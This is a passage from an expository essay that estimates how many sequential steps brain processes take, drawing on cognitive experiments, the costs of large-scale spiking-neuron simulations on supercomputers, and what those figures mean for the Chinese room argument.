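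Fodor and Pylyshyn also doubted that spikes are the right thing to count. Chemical processes in dendrites run on a wide range of time scales, and some of them might perform the computation. They argued that the hundred-step constraint "excludes nothing" until someone knows how the brain implements its basic operations.

That goes too far, as Chater and Oaksford (1990) showed with a simple example in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*. One way to add two numbers is to repeatedly take 1 from the second and add it to the first until the second reaches zero. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in less than a second, but this method would take a million rounds, or about 83 minutes at five milliseconds each. It would be far too slow even if the true limit were 10,000 steps instead of 100.

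For a million steps to fit into half a second, each would have to take half a microsecond, a two-thousandth of the length of a short spike. Fodor and Pylyshyn give no example of a process in dendrites that works at near that speed. Their better argument is that symbolic processes could run in parallel. Chater and Oaksford accept that this is possible in principle, but want to see it done. They point out that if there were an obvious way to run standard symbolic programs in a hundred steps, programmers would already be using it.

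Mallon also points out that a step has no fixed size. Clicking a print button is one step for the person at the keyboard and a great many for the computer. The same is true inside a brain. Imitating a detailed model of one cortical cell took an artificial network of five to eight layers, so a chain of a hundred neurons might be equivalent to 500 to 800 layers of simpler units. "A hundred steps" therefore means a hundred neurons responding in turn, and can't be compared directly with a hundred instructions on a chip.

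The rule shows that a brain finishes some difficult tasks in about a hundred rounds of neural activity, whether those rounds carry out symbolic rules or something else. The reply that the rule concerns only implementation is not an objection to using it in a timing estimate, because how long a computation takes is a question about implementation.

### Recognising an animal in a seventh of a second

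Half a second is the time taken to complete a response, but the brain may reach its answer well before the muscles move. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) tried to measure when the brain reaches that answer. They flashed photographs the viewers had never seen, each for 20 milliseconds. The viewers had to respond if a photograph contained an animal and do nothing if it didn't, while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity.

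About 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, signals over the front of the head began to differ sharply between photographs with an animal and those without. People asked to judge whether a photograph contains an animal are right about 94 per cent of the time and typically respond after 400 to 450 milliseconds. So well over half the reaction time passes after the brain has begun to tell the two kinds of photograph apart.

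At five milliseconds a step, 150 milliseconds allows 30 steps, and some of that time passes before the signal reaches the cortex. That leaves little time for more than a single pass through the visual areas, from those that respond to the simplest features to those that respond to whole objects.

The 150 milliseconds is only an estimate of recognition time. A difference in scalp signals might reflect the colours or textures of the photographs instead of a decision about animals. But a difference appears at the same time when people look for vehicles, and researchers have linked it to the viewer's decision rather than the pictures' physical features. The figure may also be too long in some cases, since people can start to move their eyes towards an animal in as little as 120 milliseconds.

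Practice doesn't shorten the process. *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization* (Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues, 2001) reports that people who trained on one set of photographs for three weeks categorised new scenes just as fast as the familiar ones. The researchers inferred that the number of stages can't be compressed. The result also bears on Yudkowsky's guess, because viewers could in principle have looked up the answers for photographs they had seen many times, but this would have saved no time. Either the brain processes old and new pictures the same way, or working out the answer is already as fast as remembering it.

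In a 2019 study of macaques, Kar and colleagues selected images that primates recognise easily but that feed-forward artificial networks, in which signals pass through each layer only once, tend to get wrong. They found that neural activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage in the visual pathway, came to reflect the object's identity about 30 milliseconds later for these images than for easier ones. They attributed the delay to recurrent processing, in which signals loop back or sideways and the same neurons take part in several steps.

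At five milliseconds per step, thirty milliseconds is about six more steps. Very deep artificial networks predicted the late activity better than shallow ones did, which is what we would expect if looping back has the same effect as adding layers. The delay alone isn't enough to determine the number of steps, because neurons might take longer to gather enough evidence from a difficult picture. Either way, recognition still takes tens of steps.

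### Why two easy tasks get in each other's way

People are surprisingly bad at making two simple decisions at once, even though recognition makes the brain look thoroughly parallel. *The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011) reviews the evidence. In one standard experiment, a person does two unrelated tasks as fast as possible, such as pressing a key when a light changes and naming a tone. Although the tasks use different senses and muscles, the second response comes late if the second task begins before the first is finished. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

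A common explanation is that perception and movement can overlap but choosing a response can't. Suppose, for illustration, that each task needs 100 milliseconds to perceive the signal, 200 to choose a response and 100 to make it. Either task alone takes 400 milliseconds. Now let the second signal arrive 50 milliseconds after the first. The first choice occupies the time from 100 to 300 milliseconds. The second signal is ready for a choice at 150 but has to wait until 300, so the second response comes 550 milliseconds after its signal, 150 later than it would alone. In this example,

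delay = 200 − gap between the signals

until the gap reaches 200 milliseconds and the delay disappears.

People in such experiments don't notice that their second response is slow. In a related effect, two items flash up in quick succession and a pattern immediately covers the second. Attending to the first item often makes people miss the second. With a weaker pattern, they see the second item, but the brain processes it late.

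The wait occurs because two jobs arrive together and only one processor can do that kind of work. Neither task needs the other's result, so the wait isn't depth in the strict sense. Reaction time can therefore make the chain of dependent steps look longer than it is in the tasks themselves.

The steps in an act of thought don't always follow one another strictly. Zylberberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which people added 2 to a number and then compared the total with 5. They seemed to start comparing before they had finished adding. Weak cues can also partly activate one task while a person is busy with another.

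### Searching a memorised list

An experiment on short-term memory shows how hard it is to count steps from reaction times. In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg had people memorise a few digits, then showed them one digit and timed how quickly they could report whether it was on the list. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response, whether the answer was yes or no. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorised ones one at a time and go through the whole list even after finding a match.

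If the search checks one digit at a time, a list of six digits takes 6 × 38 = 228 milliseconds, and the chain of dependent steps grows with the list. But James Townsend later proved that a parallel search can produce exactly the same times.

Suppose each comparison takes a random time that averages 38 milliseconds and follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance of finishing in the next instant never changes, however long the comparison has been running. With n digits, a serial search takes on average

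38 + 38 + ... + 38 = 38 × n milliseconds

Now suppose that all n comparisons start together but share a fixed processing capacity, so that each starts at 1/n of full speed. At that speed, any one comparison would take 38 × n milliseconds on average, but with n running, the first finishes after an average of 38 milliseconds. The remaining comparisons then share the freed capacity, and the next finishes after another 38 milliseconds on average. The average total is again 38 × n milliseconds. The distribution of total times is also identical, so no number of repeated trials could distinguish the two searches.

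Only a parallel search with a fixed capacity behaves like this. If the comparisons didn't slow each other down at all, the average time for the last of n to finish would be

38 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) milliseconds

For six digits, this kind of search would take 93 milliseconds instead of 228, and each further digit would add less time than the one before. Sternberg found that response time rose in a straight line with the number of digits, which is evidence against this kind of search.

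Sternberg found that each additional digit a person held in memory added about 38 milliseconds to their response time. That slope alone doesn't show how many operations had to wait for others. People may check the digits one at a time, so that each digit adds a step to the sequence, or they may check them all at once with a limited capacity, so that each digit adds work and slows the search without adding a step.

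### Parallel steps that feed a slow selector

Zylberberg and colleagues propose a way for the same brain to be parallel in recognition and serial in deliberate thought. They borrow the idea of a production from computer models of the mind. A production is a rule with a condition and an action, such as "if the total is above 9, carry 1". In their proposal, one mental step works like this:

1. Neurons that represent the senses and the contents of working memory send signals, all at once, to groups of neurons that stand for competing productions.

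2. Activity in each group climbs as evidence in its favour builds up, and the groups suppress one another.

3. The first group to reach a threshold wins and fires strongly, and its signal spreads to distant parts of the brain.

4. The winning production moves a muscle, shifts attention or changes what is in working memory. The changed memory then favours a different set of productions, and the next cycle begins.

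Each cycle takes about 100 to 250 milliseconds, so four to ten can occur in a second. ACT-R, a widely used computer model of human thought, averages 200 milliseconds between productions. At five milliseconds per neural step, one cycle contains 20 to 50 neural steps. The hundred-step rule is therefore consistent with conscious thought taking only a few steps a second, because each conscious step consists of many neural ones. Zylberberg and colleagues think the enormous amount of parallel work within a cycle makes up for its slowness.

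Recordings from monkeys show two such steps in order. The animals saw a screen with several curves, one of which led from the point they were looking at to a small coloured marker. They had to follow that curve, note the marker's colour, find a larger disc of the same colour and look at it. Neurons in the first visual area of the cortex began to respond 41 milliseconds after the display appeared. Their activity became stronger for the correct curve and its marker at 192 milliseconds, and began to rise for the correct disc at 435 milliseconds.

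The intervals are 151 and 243 milliseconds, both within the proposed range. This is also a true case of depth, because the monkey couldn't search for the right disc until it knew the colour. No number of extra neurons would have let both operations run at the same time.

The threshold addresses von Neumann's problem of errors that grow along a chain of operations. If every step clearly selects one production, small errors in the build-up don't carry over to the next step. Even noisy neurons can then perform a long chain of steps, although selecting the wrong production will still make the rest of the calculation go wrong.

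Most of the proposal remains a sketch. An earlier computer simulation with spiking neurons carried out two independent tasks in sequence and closely reproduced people's errors and delays in several kinds of experiment. But two tasks in sequence are far simpler than a calculation with twenty stages. Zylberberg and colleagues leave open how the brain learns sequences of productions and how neurons represent the variables in a mental program.

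### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, approach the slowness of deliberate behaviour from another direction. Instead of counting steps, they ask how much information a person can act on each second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. With five characters to a word, that is ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

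2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

The predictability matters in practice, since expert typists slow down sharply when they have to type random letters. Other activities give similar results.

| Activity | How Zheng and Meister calculated it | Bits per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 5 |
| Typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
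| Speaking to an audience | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 18 |

The 65 bits for the cube are the number of yes-or-no choices needed to pick out one of its possible arrangements, and the 226 bits for the cards are the number needed to pick out one order of the pack. By comparison, the six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. The senses therefore take in information about 100 million times faster than a person acts on it.

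In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview with both researchers, Meister points out that people take in information at about the same rate as they put it out, so the speed of fingers and tongues can't be the only limit. The cube illustrates this, because the competitor looks first and moves later, and the 12 bits per second covers only the looking.

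Another objection is that a single glance seems to contain far more than ten bits. Zheng and Meister call this an illusion. Vision is sharp only near the centre of the gaze, and people believe the rest is detailed because they find detail wherever they look. Stories of photographic memory don't change the figure much. In the strongest report, a person seemed to memorise patterns of 10,000 dots in two minutes each, a rate of nearly 100 bits per second, but no supporting experiments have followed.

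A harder objection to answer is that a brain may unconsciously absorb a great deal that its owner can never report. Zheng and Meister accept that nobody can disprove this in general, because experimenters can find out what an animal has learned only from its behaviour. They reply with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. By their calculation, even perfect adaptation would have required only about three bits. That estimate covers a simple statistic such as the angle of a stripe, but it doesn't show how much the brain might absorb about particular scenes.

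The figure of ten bits per second also depends on which actions count as different. Zheng and Meister treat the force and exact timing of each keystroke as noise because they don't change the text. But the typist's brain still has to control them, along with posture and breathing, so a measure that included all the muscles would be higher. The figure is best understood as how fast people make deliberate choices in a task, not how fast a brain computes.

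The bit rate is also a throughput, so it doesn't give the number of steps. One choice among 1,000 options each second carries ten bits, and so do five choices a second among four options each. The second would match the 200-millisecond cycle of the production models, but the bit rate can't distinguish between them.

No one knows why the rate is so low. Zheng and Meister describe central processing as strictly serial, a stronger claim than Zylberberg and colleagues make, and note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A shortage of neurons seems an unlikely reason. A realistic model of a simple decision needs only 2,000 neurons, and the prefrontal cortex, which is closely involved in planning and choice, has about a billion, enough for 500,000 such circuits in parallel. Zheng and Meister suggest that brains first evolved to steer an animal, which can only be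 in one place and move in one direction at a time, and that thought inherited this restriction. Meister adds in The Transmitter that the extra neurons may be needed for switching quickly between tasks, as when a driver looks from the road to the mirror to the speedometer.

None of these explanations involves neurons working one at a time, as the serial estimate does. The visual cortex, which is made of much the same kinds of cells as the prefrontal cortex, processes some 10,000 patches of the visual field at once.

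### From recognising an animal to multiplying numbers

Mental acts vary widely in how many steps they take. The next table uses five milliseconds for a neural step and 200 milliseconds for one cycle of the selector. The times for the two multiplications are rough assumptions.

| Act | Time | Neural steps in a row | Selector cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling an animal picture from others | 150 milliseconds | 30 | Less than 1 |
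| Naming a picture | 500 milliseconds | 100 | 2 or 3 |
| Multiplying 47 by 6 | 4 seconds | 800 | 20 |
| Multiplying two seven-digit numbers | 1 minute | 12,000 | 300 |

These figures are upper limits on the number of steps, since a person may pause or spend several cycles keeping a number in mind.

Someone who multiplies 47 by 6 might work out that 6 × 40 is 240 and that 6 × 7 is 42, then add the two. Recalling each product is probably much like recognising a picture, a quick parallel act that draws on memory. The addition requires both products, which could be found at the same time, but a person usually finds them one after the other and holds the first in memory meanwhile. The calculation therefore has a depth of two, but the person performs at least three operations in a row.

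The difference grows with bigger numbers. Long multiplication of two seven-digit numbers involves 49 products of single digits and about as many additions. A person does these roughly one hundred operations in sequence. Ignoring carries, a machine with enough processors could find all 49 products in one round and add them in pairs in six more rounds.

The time a parallel machine needs therefore depends on whether it must simulate the person's brain or only produce the answer. A simulation would have to work through the whole minute in order, in 60,000 steps that each simulate one millisecond. With one processor per neuron and one microsecond per update, that would ideally take 60 milliseconds. A program that only has to multiply the numbers can use the seven rounds.

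## What brain-scale simulations measure

Real machines take far less time than the serial estimate but far more than the ideal parallel time. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) describes the simulation closest to the running example. It ran 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of small calculations at once, and one second of activity took 65 seconds to simulate. The serial estimate for that many neurons is 2.7 years, and the ideal time with a processor for every neuron is a millisecond. How close a simulation gets to the ideal depends on how evenly the program divides the work among the processors and how long they spend sending spikes and waiting for one another.

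### One simulation cycle

A large simulation divides the neurons among thousands of processors. Each processor usually also stores the synapses through which its own neurons receive input. The program then repeats a cycle, which Schöfmann and colleagues divide into four phases in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*:

1. Update: each processor works out new voltages for its own neurons and notes which of them fire.

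2. Collect: the processors pack the identity numbers of the firing neurons into lists.

3. Exchange: the processors send one another these lists.

4. Deliver: each processor looks up which of its own neurons receive input from the neurons on the lists. It adds the strength of each synapse to the target's input, in a slot for the time step at which the spike is due.

The shortest synaptic delay in the model determines how much biological time one cycle can cover. If no spike takes effect in less than 1.5 milliseconds, each processor can simulate 1.5 milliseconds of activity before it needs data from the others. *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) used that delay for a network on Japan's K computer and updated the voltages every 0.1 milliseconds, so each cycle contained 15 updates and one second of activity took 667 cycles. The network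 that Schöfmann and colleagues simulated has delays as short as 0.1 milliseconds, so it needs 10,000 cycles for one second of activity.

The waiting happens at the exchange, where processors that finish early sit idle until the slowest has sent its list. Roughly,

time per cycle = computing time of the slowest processor + exchange time

With cycles of 0.1 milliseconds, a simulation keeps up with the brain only if all four phases together take 0.1 milliseconds or less.

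Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, reduced the waiting by letting processors run several steps ahead before they all synchronise. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neuron to a saved earlier state and recalculates from there. If the neuron turns out not to have fired, the program sends an "anti-spike" to cancel the spike it already sent. Together with faster messaging, this made a model of the marmoset brain run up to 1.4 times as fast as on the original simulator, on up to 174 compute nodes (the linked computers that make up a supercomputer).

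### Strong and weak scaling

Researchers test the benefit of extra processors in two ways. Strong scaling keeps the network the same and adds processors. Weak scaling enlarges the network along with the machine, so that each processor's share of the work stays the same. If a run takes time T₀ on P₀ processors and T₁ on a larger number P₁, then

strong-scaling efficiency = (T₀ × P₀) / (T₁ × P₁)

weak-scaling efficiency = T₀ / T₁

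Strong-scaling efficiency is 100 per cent when doubling the number of processors halves the time needed to simulate the same network. Weak-scaling efficiency is 100 per cent when doubling both the number of processors and the size of the network leaves that time unchanged.

Programs can fall well short of a speedup proportional to the number of cores. *Distributed simulation of polychronous and plastic spiking neural networks* (2013) reports that 128 cores ran a network only 42 times as fast as one core, a strong-scaling efficiency of 33 per cent. The researchers first suspected the time spent sending messages, but after improving the messaging they attributed most of the loss to uneven work across cores. A core has more to do when its neurons fire faster or receive more spikes, and its running time also fluctuates for reasons unrelated to the simulated network.

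*A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) reports a case of poor weak scaling. When the machine grew from 3 host computers to 30 and the network grew with it, the simulation time rose from 237 to 667 seconds, an efficiency of 36 per cent. That figure is rough because each size was run only once, on computers shared with other users.

Neither kind of efficiency measures speed relative to a brain. Slow code can score higher than fast code because it spends longer computing, so exchanging data between processors takes up a smaller share of its running time.

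### A small network that outran the brain

Schöfmann and colleagues simulated a standard benchmark network, a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. The simulation ran 22.7 times faster than biological time, so one second of activity took 44 milliseconds. The serial estimate for that same second, at one microsecond per update, is almost 13 minutes.

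The machine had four IPUs, processors that Graphcore designed for machine learning. Each IPU contains 1,472 cores, and each core runs six threads, or streams of instructions, in turn, so the four processors ran 35,328 threads in total. Each core has its own small memory, from which it can fetch any item in six clock cycles. Fast access matters because the calculations are simple and processors in such simulations spend much of their time waiting for data. A complete simulation cycle, with all four phases, took 4.4 microseconds.

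With eight IPUs, the same network ran at most 15.6 times faster than biological time. Each cycle took 6.4 microseconds, and the strong-scaling efficiency was 34 per cent. Doubling the hardware halved the number of neurons each core had to update, but updating was already the shortest phase, and spikes now had to travel between more chips. Schöfmann and colleagues conclude that a network with so little computation benefits most from a compact machine with short communication paths.

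Delivery took the longest of the four phases, partly because its work is hard to share out evenly. The average load on a thread in one step of 0.1 milliseconds is easy to calculate:

77,169 neurons × 3.2 spikes per second × 0.0001 seconds = 24.7 spikes

24.7 spikes × 3,880 synapses = about 95,800 synaptic events

95,800 events / 35,328 threads = 2.7 events per thread

The busiest thread has about 18 events, and the others must wait for it to finish. If delivery time were proportional to the number of events, the average thread would be idle for about 85 per cent of this phase. Chance alone could cause this unevenness, because a handful of spikes lands on different threads at each step and one spike can activate several synapses on the same thread. On eight IPUs, the average load falls to about 1.4 events, but the heaviest load probably falls by less than half.

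The figure of 18 comes from a calculation with random spikes, not from a measurement. The calculation assumes that all neurons fire independently at the same average rate, so the real imbalance could be greater.

Scattering the synapses at random over all the threads would reduce the heaviest load to about 12 events, but the busiest thread would then have to look through about 10 incoming spikes per step to find its synapses. Schöfmann and colleagues accepted a less even load to reduce that number to 4.

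Other machines have run the same benchmark at very different speeds. In 2018 it took 20 times biological time on SpiNNaker, a machine built for brain simulation. A year later, researchers got it to run in exactly biological time on SpiNNaker by redistributing the work on the synapses. A single consumer graphics card has since reached a real-time factor of 0.27, and the IPUs reached 0.044. The slowest run took about 450 times as long as the fastest with the same neurons and synapses, so a real-time factor depends at least as much on the machine and the program as on the network.

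The record also excludes the roughly 130 seconds it took to build the table that directs spikes to their synapses, and the timed runs didn't copy the spikes out of the machine. This hardly matters for long simulations, because simulating a day of activity takes about an hour. Size is the greater obstacle, because the next standard models have at least ten times as many neurons and would be hard to fit into the IPUs' own memory.

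### The K computer

The 2013 run on the K computer simulated a network of 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, and took 40 minutes to produce one second of activity. Kunkel and colleagues were mainly interested in the network's size, and they used nearly all of the machine's memory, about 1.3 petabytes (1.3 million gigabytes).

Each processor had eight cores, so the run's 6.3 processor-years come to about 50 core-years. For comparison, the serial formula with 10,000 updates per neuron gives

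1.86 × 10^9 neurons × 10,000 updates × 0.000001 seconds = 1.86 × 10^7 seconds

which is 215 days. The actual run used about 85 times as much core time. Adding the roughly 5 × 10^13 synaptic events, at a tenth of a microsecond each, would raise the estimate by only 58 days.

So the serial estimate was far below the total core time, but far above the time the run took. The formula has no term for exchanging spikes, waiting or fetching data from memory. Kunkel and colleagues found evidence that memory was especially important. When they rewrote the program to store synapses more compactly, the same networks ran faster, although the calculations for the neurons and synapses had not changed.

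Because the network was spread over more than 660,000 cores and each neuron had only about 6,000 targets, nearly every core had no target for a given spike, and most of the others had only one. The program still sent every spike to all the processors, and each had to check whether the spike was meant for one of its neurons.

### Simulations with 86 billion neurons

Lu and colleagues reduced this traffic by placing neurons that exchange many spikes on the same GPU. This cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to half compared with filling the GPUs one after another. They also arranged the GPUs in groups and sent spikes between groups through "bridge" GPUs, so each GPU needed far fewer direct connections. The other nodes still had to wait for the slowest one.

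A simulation can also divide neurons among processors according to the layout of the tissue. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* describes a program that cuts layered sheets of neurons into tiles and gives one tile to each processor.

Lu and colleagues measured how firing rate affects running time. Simulating one second took 65 seconds at an average of 7 spikes per neuron per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30. Extending the line through the first two results suggests that the simulation would take about 53 seconds even if no neuron fired. At low firing rates, most of the time therefore goes on work that doesn't depend on spikes. At one spike per second, which is closer to the likely average in the human cortex, the same line gives about 55 seconds.

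Two later papers cover networks with even more synapses. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) estimates how large a network would fit on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Real-time factor |
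| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kunkel and colleagues, random network | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | One voltage per neuron | K computer, 82,944 nodes | About 2,400 |
| Lu and colleagues, human brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | One voltage per neuron | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Biophysically detailed | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | – |
| Golosio and colleagues, macaque visual areas | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | One voltage per neuron | 32 GPUs | About 15 |
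| Golosio and colleagues, random network | 20 billion | 100 trillion | One voltage per neuron | JUPITER | None (a projection) |
| Feng, Lyu and colleagues, human brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion | One voltage per neuron | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | – |

The mouse simulation shows how much the choice of neuron model matters. It used more nodes than any other run in the table to simulate only 9 million neurons, or about 62 per node, compared with almost 25 million per node for Lu and colleagues. Feng, Lyu and colleagues report the mouse simulation's size but not its running time.

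The number of synapses is a better guide to computing time than the number of neurons. Lu and colleagues' human model has about 20,000 times as many neurons as the macaque model but only 2,000 times as many synapses. Multiplying the number of GPUs by the running time gives 480 GPU-seconds for the macaque model and about 911,000 for the human model, or 1,900 times as many. The close match with the synapse ratio is partly luck, because the two teams used different chips and programs.

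The JUPITER figures are estimates for a network that nobody had run. The largest network that Golosio and colleagues simulated in this way had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of another supercomputer. To estimate what a much larger network would need, they had four processes each build one share of it, as if the rest existed, and measured the memory and set-up time. The results suggest that a network with as many neurons and synapses as the human cortex would fit on JUPITER, but they don't show how fast it would run, because the four processes never simulated any activity. The memory estimate may also be somewhat low, since some of the actual runs needed more memory than this method had predicted.

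CerebroSim's speed relative to a brain is also unknown. Its main stage took about 2,900 seconds to compute, but the paper doesn't state how much biological time that covered or how long each time step was.

### Using delays to hide communication

The most useful evidence from CerebroSim is about communication. The program ran as 294,912 processes, and each sent spikes to an average of about 19,000 others, in messages averaging 357 bytes. Links in a supercomputer's network approach full speed only when messages are several thousand bytes long, and Feng, Lyu and colleagues calculate that 357-byte messages would use about 4.4 per cent of a link's capacity.

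Their program therefore combines messages going the same way and sends them across the machine in several hops. At each stop, the receiving process unpacks the messages, keeps the ones meant for it and repacks the rest with others going in the same direction.

The program also takes advantage of the time that spikes need to travel in a brain. In the model, the average delay between a spike and its effect was about 76 time steps, ranging from 1 to 354. The program first sends other processors the spikes that are due immediately, then uses spare network capacity to send later ones in advance. The receiving process holds each spike until it is due, so the simulation's result doesn't change.

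Most of the exchange can then happen while the processors are computing. A cycle takes roughly as long as the longer of the computing and exchange times, rather than their sum. The brain's signal delays thus help the simulation run faster. The new method improved overall performance by 59 to 262 per cent over the standard method, in which every process receives all the spikes and discards those it doesn't need. Part of that gain came from having fewer unwanted spikes to discard.

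The simulation scaled well to larger machines. When the network and the machine grew together from 144 nodes to 18,432, weak-scaling efficiency was 91 per cent for the main stage, or 77 per cent with start-up and shutdown included. Quadrupling the nodes from 4,608 to 18,432 made the whole-brain network run about 3.8 times as fast, a strong-scaling efficiency of 94 per cent.

A network half that size had an efficiency of 93 per cent up to 9,216 nodes but only 71 per cent at 18,432, so the last doubling of nodes made the simulation only about 1.5 times as fast. Each node then had too little computation to cover the time spent on communication, much as in the small benchmark on eight IPUs. The whole-brain network would presumably lose efficiency in the same way on a machine a few times larger than LineShine.

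### Wiring from scans and statistics

Nobody has mapped the connections of a whole human brain. Lu and colleagues based their network on brain scans of one person, which they divided into about 24,000 small blocks called voxels. They set the number of neurons in each voxel according to its volume of grey matter, with an average of about 3.6 million. They used diffusion MRI, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, to estimate how likely two voxels are to be connected. CerebroSim used the same approach. Such scans can show that two regions are linked, but not which way the signals travel or which neuron connects to which. The programs assign the individual connections at random within limits set by the scans.

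Because its wiring is random, CerebroSim can regenerate synapses from the same random seed whenever a neuron fires, instead of storing them. In a test on 144 nodes, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 per cent of the original. A measured wiring diagram could not be regenerated from a seed, so the program would have to store every connection.

It's less clear whether real wiring would make a simulation faster or slower. Kunkel and colleagues call their random network a worst case for communication because it has no clusters that a program could keep together on one processor. Real brains have many local connections, which would reduce communication between processors. They also have some neurons with exceptionally many synapses, which would make the load on the processors less even.

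The model that ran in 65 seconds also has too few synapses. Lu and colleagues gave each neuron an average of 1,000 inputs, or 100 in the cerebellum, and note that a human neuron can have up to 10,000. Those averages add up to 23.9 trillion inputs, half the total they report, perhaps because each input acts through two types of receptor. They estimate that ten times as many synapses would require about nine times as much hardware, which would mean about 126,000 GPUs. Their model also leaves out synaptic delays. CerebroSim includes delays and has about twice as many synapses, but that is still only about 1,200 per neuron.

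### Learning and thought

Neither of the human-brain models can learn, because the strengths of their synapses never change. The older K computer run included a learning rule, which strengthened or weakened a synapse according to the timing of the spikes on either side of it. The rule applied to the 64 per cent of connections that linked excitatory neurons. This added to the computation, but the network's connections and input were random, so it had nothing useful to learn in one second. Learning in a brain can take hours or days. At a real-time factor of 65, simulating one day would take more than two months.

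Lu and colleagues tried to connect their model with a mental task. They first adjusted a smaller version, with 200 million neurons and about 100 synapses each, until its activity matched brain scans of a person at rest, with an average correlation of 0.93. The same person then looked at pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant each one was, in 30 trials. The researchers worked out what input would make the model's main visual area behave like the person's, and fed that input into the model.

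The match was very close in the visual area, with a correlation of 0.98, as expected, since they had fitted the input to the data there. Across the whole brain, the correlation averaged 0.53. They also trained a statistical model to predict the person's ratings from the real scans and applied it to the simulated activity. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the actual ratings.

This suggests that some information about the pictures spread through the simulated brain much as it does through a real one. But the simulated brain's input came from the person's scans, not from the pictures, and a separate statistical model turned its activity into ratings. The scans were also 0.8 seconds apart, more than five times as long as people need to tell a picture of an animal from other pictures. Even a perfect match with the scans therefore wouldn't show that the steps of a thought happen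 at the right times in the simulated brain.

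## What the estimates do to forecasts and thought experiments

Philosophers and forecasters both use estimates of how much computing a brain does. In the philosophers' examples, people usually do the computing by hand, which makes it easy to see the difference between the total work and the longest chain of dependent steps.

### Simulating a brain by hand

Suppose a person with pencil and paper could update one neuron every second. One pass over the brain would take

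86,000,000,000 × 1 second = 8.6 × 10^10 seconds

or about 2,700 years, and would move the simulated brain forward by one millisecond. A full second of activity needs 1,000 passes, which would take 2.7 million years.

If the world's 8 billion people shared the job, each would handle 10 or 11 neurons. A pass would then take 11 seconds, and the whole simulated second about three hours. With one person for every neuron, the simulated second would take 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. Extra people couldn't shorten that, because each pass can't start until the one before is finished.

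These times leave out the spikes that people would have to send one another. With 10^14 synapses and an average of 0.16 to 1 spike per neuron per second, each of the 8 billion people would receive 2,000 to 12,500 messages. Reading them at one second each would add between half an hour and three and a half hours, and uneven loads would add more. At the higher rate, a person would get 12.5 messages per pass on average, but if spikes landed at random, the busiest person would get about 40. Everyone else would have to wait, so the three hours would become about 14.

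One second per update is also optimistic. Few people can multiply and add numbers of several digits in less than a minute, and at a minute per update, the three hours become more than a week.

### Speed and the Chinese room

John Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and his answers convince people outside that someone in the room understands the language. Searle argued that the man understands nothing, and concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

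Some of Searle's critics proposed a program that imitates the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied by imagining a man who opens and shuts valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse. Searle thought there would still be no understanding. The hand-simulation figures apply to this version. A man working alone, at one second per neuron, would need about 8 million years to produce a reply that takes a brain three seconds.

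The original room's speed depends on its rule book, since the room doesn't have to imitate a brain. The rules could be those of a language model. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil estimates that a leading model of early 2024 used 10^11 to 10^12 arithmetic operations per token. At one operation a second, the man would take 3,200 to 32,000 years to produce one token.

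Eight billion people could do that much arithmetic in 13 to 125 seconds, but the model's roughly 200 matrix multiplications have to be done in order. If each number in a result is a sum of 10,000 products, each matrix multiplication takes one round of multiplying and 14 rounds of adding in pairs. At one second per round, that is about 3,000 rounds, or 50 minutes, per token. For a team this large, most of the delay comes from the number of rounds that have to be done one after another.

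Nobody could carry out Searle's experiment with a simulated brain, then, but he only needed it to be possible in principle. Readers tend to picture a man shuffling a few slips of paper, which doesn't look like understanding. The real process would be so much larger and longer that their intuition about it is poor evidence. This removes one reason for agreeing with Searle, though it doesn't show that the room understands anything.

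In 1990, Paul and Patricia Churchland made a related point by imagining a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. Light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves, but the room stays dark because he waves the magnet only a few times a second, whereas visible light oscillates about 5 × 10^14 times a second. The darkness therefore doesn't show that light is something else. Searle replied that the comparison fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, while a program's symbols have no causal powers beyond producing the next step. If he is right about symbols, speeding up Searle's room would not help.

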